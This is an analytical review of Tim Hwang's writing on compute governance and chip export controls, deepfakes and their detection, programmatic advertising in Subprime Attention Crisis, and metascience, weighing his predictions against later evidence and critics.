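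The paper describes three uses for this control. Governments can gain visibility, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. They can change the allocation of compute by subsidising it for universities, say, or withholding it from a rival. They can also enforce rules, perhaps through chips that several parties must unlock before a risky training run. Hwang's proposals were mostly about allocation. He said little about visibility and did not suggest that chips themselves could enforce a rule. The authors disagree about which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

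*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says in its first footnote that Hwang was "among the first" to highlight the importance of compute for AI governance, though in less detail than the 2024 paper. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had raised the monitoring of compute a month before Hwang's paper, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the 2024 paper. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the export controls, traces the idea to the same report and to early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

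It is unclear whether Hwang influenced policy. The Cairo Review says that former CSET staff drove the Biden administration's chip controls, and CSET published Hwang's 2020 paper. In it, he thanked Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, who both later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, for comments on drafts. But that paper was about funding research, and the connection shows only that future officials knew his work. The footnote is better evidence, but only that researchers recognized his work six years later.

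### Four predictions against the evidence

Hwang's prediction that rivalry over AI would largely become rivalry over chips has held up best. The United States has rewritten its chip rules repeatedly, and China has retaliated with controls on minerals. The Cairo Review says the 2022 controls also drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. TechSpot describes Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad. This suggests that the restrictions matter, since the companies would have less reason to rent if they could buy or make enough advanced chips at home.

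He was also right that advanced training would stay in a few large facilities. He expected inference to spread to devices, which has only partly happened. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI compute already goes to inference and that consumer hardware cannot serve the largest models efficiently at scale. Most people therefore use these models through cloud services. Downloadable models are the main exception, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy once a developer releases the weights. Hwang had expected inference to spread because specialised chips run faster and use less energy, but the spread of downloadable models depends on developers choosing to release them.

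The claim that compute would replace data looked wrong for several years. The language models that came to dominate the field learned from vast amounts of web text, and researchers found that performance improved predictably as developers increased model size, data and compute together. Hwang had allowed for data and compute being complements in a footnote to his 2018 paper, where he gave the benefits of more data as a reason to expect continued demand for compute. Reinforcement learning has since revived part of his original argument. For example, DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by having it make many attempts at mathematics and programming problems and rewarding the ones that passed an automatic check. As in self-play, computation generates the experience. The method works best where a program can check the answer, a limit much like the one Hwang gave for self-play,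 and it usually starts from a model already trained on human text.

Hwang's fourth claim was that control over chips might weaken because one-shot and transfer learning could reduce the need for compute. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples and apply knowledge across fields, but they acquired these abilities through enormous training runs. By 2020 Hwang himself listed few-shot learning among the methods that tend to need more compute. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, and China's DeepSeek released strong models despite the controls. However, leading developers have used the computation they save for still larger projects. In November 2026, American senators cited estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind. That is a short lead after four years of controls, but nobody knows how long the lead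 would have been without them.

Evasion of export controls has been a more direct problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that is right, they draw as much power as about 60 clusters of 20,000 H100s. EconoTimes reports that American officials have been investigating possible chip diversion since 2024 in a case centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling on 3 December 2026. Hwang's argument dealt mainly with chip factories, which are easy to find, but their products are small and valuable.

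Chinese-made chips are another way around the controls. Huawei's Ascend chips already run some of DeepSeek's models, and The Cairo Review describes Huawei's efforts to overhaul the whole chip supply chain in China. Running a model, called inference, is easier to divide among weaker chips than a large training run. SemiAnalysis thinks the November rule may lead Chinese companies to train models at home and run them abroad, which would mean doing the harder job, training, on whatever chips they have in China.

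### Objections to governing through compute

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models can overtake older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training or let it use more computation when it answers. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They call training compute a rough proxy and expect direct tests of a model's abilities to allow better rules. But they argue that, other things being equal, compute is still one of the most reliable signs of a system's potential impact. A developer can also estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. This supports using a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to decide which are dangerous. The spread of reinforcement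 learning and longer reasoning has strengthened Hooker's objection since 2024.

Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, treat concentration as a harm in itself. In *Computational Power and AI*, they argue that control of chips and cloud services lets a few companies shape what others build and charge them for access. They draw on Hooker's earlier idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Hwang had also written that hardware shapes researchers' methods and predicted that the largest technology companies would gain power, but he treated concentration in chipmaking as an opportunity for governments. A regulator that relies on a few large companies to monitor everyone else has a reason to keep them large. Sastry and colleagues reply that rules can exempt small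 users and governments can subsidise compute for universities and public bodies. The subsidies may do little to reduce concentration because, as they acknowledge, credits for commercial cloud services strengthen the same providers.

Opponents of the export controls say the policy's harms outweigh its benefits. The Cairo Review puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and says it will reduce companies' research budgets. Nvidia, at least, does not seem short of money. ABC News reports that its share price rose more than 1,300 percent between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and October 2026, although it has since fallen sharply. The Cairo Review essay also argues that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Defenders answer that China was already trying to do so, and Hwang's account of its 2014 investment plan supports them. But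 China's effort became more concerted after the 2015 restrictions on Chinese supercomputing, so both sides may be right.

The essay's other warnings are harder to test. It says the controls make a conflict over Taiwan more likely and prevent an international agreement on AI safety, a drawback that Pascal and Hwang would have recognised in 2019. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defends the controls, arguing that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. He answers the claim that the controls do nothing, but not the claim that they make cooperation harder. The essay itself describes a closed-door meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China presented its new AI safety network, so more than two years of controls had not ended contact.

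## Hwang's writing on deepfakes, online advertising and science

In 2020, the year he proposed his terrain strategy, Hwang also published a book on online advertising and two papers on deepfakes, which are audio, images or video faked with machine learning. In the deepfake papers he reasoned much as he had in the chip paper, asking what inputs a faker needs and who can get them. He concluded that the danger was real but narrower than most commentators believed.

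### Deepfakes

Hwang's *Deepfakes*, a primer that NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published in May 2020, lists what a propagandist needs to make a good fake. The software is mostly free, but someone has to know how to train a model, and the GPUs cost several thousand dollars each. One leading research team had used eight. The propagandist also needs plenty of recordings of the target. These are easy to find for a head of state but scarce for most other people, so fakes of most people are worse. A person still has to write a believable script. Cruder methods cost almost nothing and often work. Propagandists had altered the speed of videos of Nancy Pelosi to make her seem drunk, and had passed off a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman as one of the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982.

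Making a deepfake costs less once somebody turns a trained model into an app. FakeApp, which grew out of a Reddit community that made fake pornography, let people with no technical background swap one face for another. Its removal made little difference, because free replacements soon appeared. Hwang expected more such apps but thought their output would be fairly easy to detect. Deepfake detectors are models trained on real and fake examples, and they tend to fail on fakes made by methods missing from their training data. A popular app fills the web with examples that researchers can use to train detectors. An attacker who builds a new model can hold back its output until a crucial moment, leaving researchers no examples to train on beforehand.

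Later in 2020, Hwang developed this argument in a report for Georgetown's CSET. He concluded that crude deepfakes would become easier to make, but that detection could keep them "largely at bay". Tailored deepfakes from technically skilled groups would be the greater threat over time. Even a moderately funded campaign could get what it needed to make one, so Hwang named three other limits on attackers. Suitable data may not exist. Training takes time, which makes it harder to exploit current news. Attackers also want to avoid attribution, and a custom-built tool may point to the few groups able to build it, whereas anyone could have used a popular app.

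His four recommendations would mostly make detection cheaper. He wanted platforms and researchers to run a deepfake "zoo", a free collection of fakes gathered as they appear online. He proposed common standards for reporting progress in generative models, so that analysts could tell what attackers could do. He also wanted governments and foundations to fund the work of turning detection research into simple apps, with regular training for journalists and other likely targets.

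The fourth was to spread "radioactive" data. Before releasing a dataset, its publisher makes slight, consistent changes to it. A model trained on the marked data reproduces traces of these changes in its fakes, and a detector can look for them. Attackers could avoid the marks by collecting their own data, but that would take time and money. The Facebook research that Hwang cited in the primer aimed to determine whether a model had been trained on a particular dataset. Recognising a single fake without access to the model that made it goes beyond that task. Marking also doesn't affect the unmarked copies that people have already downloaded.

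Chesney, Citron and Farid (2020) made the best-known objection in *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, which responded to Hwang's remarks to the press and came out before the Georgetown report. They wrote that deepfakes were already ruining lives. Of about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 percent were sexual, and nearly all of those put women's faces into pornography without their consent. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub stopped writing for months after one such video brought her death and rape threats. They also doubted that detection would defeat deepfakes, because defenders had struggled for decades against spam and viruses, and a post does most of its damage within hours, before a platform can judge it. They warned of a "liar's dividend", in which the guilty dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Hwang's primer mentions both fake pornography and the liar's dividend, but its subject is political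 propaganda, so the two sides were partly discussing different harms.

The record on elections favours Hwang. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a major election in 2024. The nearest thing to an exception was a fake audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 vote. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the research firm Graphika, studied propaganda operations, several of them linked to Russia and China. The operators used AI mainly to produce large amounts of poor material, such as copied news sites with the AI instructions left in the articles, and few real people engaged with it. Hwang had made a similar point in August 2020 about Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election. According to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential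 Impact*, he thought the agency achieved a lot with cheap labour and had little to gain from small AI projects.

The same evidence counts against his second conclusion. If tailored fakes had become the main threat, some of these operations should have used them, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign. However, they can only study exposed operations, and good tailored fakes are the kind most likely to escape exposure. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation, reporting that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious because deceiving people could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. Hwang's list of deterrents for attackers doesn't include these risks, although the fear of attribution is similar.

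Criminals took up tailored fakes more readily than propagandists did. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. By then, half an hour of audio in a chosen person's voice cost less than $10, according to *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*. CSIS, a think tank, published that brief the week before the 2024 American election. At that price the distinction between crude and tailored fakes starts to break down, since an attacker can imitate a particular person without building a model.

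CSIS also tested whether people can recognise fakes. Nearly 1,300 North Americans judged whether items were real or synthetic and were right 51.2 percent of the time. The synthetic items were all made with publicly available tools. Participants did worst on still images, at 49 percent, and best on video with sound, at 55 percent. The experiment suggests that training people to spot fakes by eye will achieve little, but it does not refute Hwang, who hoped that software would detect them.

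Detection software has not worked as well as Hwang expected either. Raza reports that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the election fakes, and that automated detectors played little part. The worst harm occurred where platforms' detectors cannot easily scan. In South Korea in 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools and spread mainly through encrypted group chats. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Such counts depend partly on how hard investigators look, but that cannot easily explain so steep a rise. These are mostly crude fakes made with ordinary apps, the kind that Hwang thought detection would contain. They cause the harm that Chesney and colleagues had put first.

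### *Subprime Attention Crisis*

Hwang's doubts about online advertising go back at least to 2013, when he and the activist Adi Kamdar wrote a working paper on "peak advertising". Benton (2013) quotes its claim that measures of effectiveness had been falling since the first banner advertisement in 1994. Two years at Google added to his curiosity. In Hwang and Weigel's *Adtech and the Attention Economy* (2020), a recorded conversation, he says that about 80 percent of Google's money came from ads but few people could explain how the ad system worked. *Subprime Attention Crisis*, published that October, explains the system and warns that the market might collapse.

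The book is about "programmatic" advertising, in which software buys and sells ad space. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's system offers the empty ad slot to an exchange, with some information about the page and the visitor. Advertisers have already set their own software to target a certain kind of person and bid up to a maximum price. The programs bid, the highest bidder above the publisher's minimum price wins, and the ad loads with the rest of the page. The process takes milliseconds. Some of the people who designed these markets came from Wall Street and deliberately copied the stock exchange.

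Hwang compared this market with the trade in subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit. Banks bundled the loans and sold them to investors, who suffered enormous losses when borrowers stopped paying.

| | Subprime mortgages | Programmatic advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque goods | Investors could not easily tell which loans a bundle contained | Advertisers often cannot tell where an ad ran or who saw it |
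| Doubtful value | Many borrowers were unlikely to repay | Many ads go unseen, and some of the "viewers" are programs |
| Interested intermediaries | Banks and rating agencies earned fees as sales grew | Agencies and platforms earn more as spending grows |

Hwang gives extensive evidence of waste. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet cites several of the book's figures. A 2014 Google report suggested that nobody saw 56.1 percent of the ads displayed online. Up to half of clicks on mobile ads may be accidents, and fraud may take as much as one dollar in three. Intermediaries can keep up to 70 percent of what an advertiser pays. Platforms also measure their own performance. Facebook overstated how long people watched its videos by about 60 to 80 percent, and some publishers had dismissed journalists to hire video producers.

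Waste on this scale does not by itself make a bubble, because advertisers who know that more than half of their ads go unseen can bid less for each one. Hwang needed to show that they pay more than the ads are worth, and his best-known example supports this only in part. Procter & Gamble cut about $200 million from its digital advertising and noticed no change in what consumers did. But a company looking for savings presumably cuts its least useful ads first, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. Tushnet adds that Procter & Gamble can leave the big online venues because its products are in shops everywhere, unlike those of most advertisers.

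Controlled experiments are more informative. Brad Honigberg describes one set in CSIS's *The Fragility of Digital Advertising and the Future of the Attention Economy*, a favourable essay on the book. The experiments measured "lift", which is how much seeing an ad changes a person's chance of buying. Advertisers usually count the purchases that follow an ad, but targeted ads go to people who were likely to buy anyway. In half of fifteen experiments on Facebook, estimates had overstated lift at least threefold. This is strong evidence that ads are overvalued, although an ad with a third of its claimed effect can still be worth buying.

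Hwang did not want to wait for a crash, because he thought Google and Facebook could survive one better than the news sites that depend on the same money. In *One Weird Trick for Destroying the Digital Economy*, an interview with Solis for *The Nation*, he called for a "controlled demolition", which meant deflating the market slowly enough for other business models to grow. He proposed a disclosure law modelled on the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling shares to publish information about themselves. Sellers of advertising would have to report how they target ads, whether the ads work and how much fraud there is. He also proposed a group, half research institute and half "trolls", that would leak embarrassing documents. He had already set up AdLeaker, a number on the messaging app Signal where people in the industry could send him tips.

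Most reviewers accepted his account of the industry's faults, but several did not accept that online advertising was a bubble. Publishers Weekly's *Subprime Attention Crisis* calls the book a "bracing debut", while *The Ad Tech Bubble Is Set to Burst (For Real This Time!)*, from the trade publication AdMonsters, finds the mortgage comparison "kinda tortured" but grants that Hwang has some very good points. Barrett (2022), in *Tim Hwang, Subprime Attention Crisis*, points out that the mortgage bubble burst because borrowers defaulted, and that Hwang names no equivalent event in advertising. Advertisers who discover that they have overpaid can spend less next month. She also asks why online advertising should crash when earlier markets for attention, such as television, did not. Hwang made that question harder to answer when he told Moira Weigel that online ads might be "just as bad" as the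 older kinds, because companies paid for those older ads for decades without knowing which ones worked.

Tushnet agreed that the market was full of fraud but doubted that it would correct itself, because advertisers have budgets to spend and few better places to spend them. She wanted anti-fraud rules, including requirements that ad sellers know who their customers are.

The collapse has not come. American internet advertising revenue rose 13.9 percent in 2025, to $294.6 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Creator advertising now a core media channel* (2026). WrittenlyHub's *US Digital Advertising Hits a Record $294.6B, With Creators at the Center* reports from the same industry survey that programmatic advertising, which Hwang thought the most fragile part, grew 20.5 percent, to $162.4 billion. Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer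 caution* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm WARC that worldwide spending on all advertising will rise 11.9 percent in 2026, to $1.34 trillion. Growth does not prove that the ads work, and Hwang had warned that bubbles can last a long time. But a forecast that allows for any delay is almost impossible to test, and six years of growth are hard to reconcile with a market about to collapse.

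Emanuele Landi, a consultant, offers a version of the argument that fits the figures better. Writing about the 2026 Italian edition in TVREV's *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst*, he says the default has already happened but "it's simply never declared". On his view, advertisers lose a little on every ad because they get less attention than they pay for, and there may never be a crash. The publishers Hwang worried about are losing ground anyway. WARC expects publishing's advertising income to shrink by 2.4 percent in 2026, while social media, search and retail sites take 66.4 percent of the total, according to Rijo (2026), in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*.

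### The organisation of research

Hwang has since taken up metascience, the study of how people fund, organise and carry out science and how they could do it better. He writes about it in his newsletter, *Macroscience*. Some of his 2020 proposals, such as the terrain strategy and the common reporting standards for generative models, already belonged to this field.

Later deepfake research shows why such arrangements matter. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, published between 2017 and 2025, and found that 71 percent dealt with videos of public figures. Only one was mainly about sexual images that people make of those around them. Raza attributes this to researchers choosing problems for which a shared test dataset exists. Such a dataset gives a student earlier results to compare against and a measure that reviewers recognise. To study telephone scams, a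 student first has to build a dataset and defend it. Hwang's zoo was meant to give researchers shared examples, but it would not have corrected this imbalance, because a free public collection could not include sexual images of schoolchildren.
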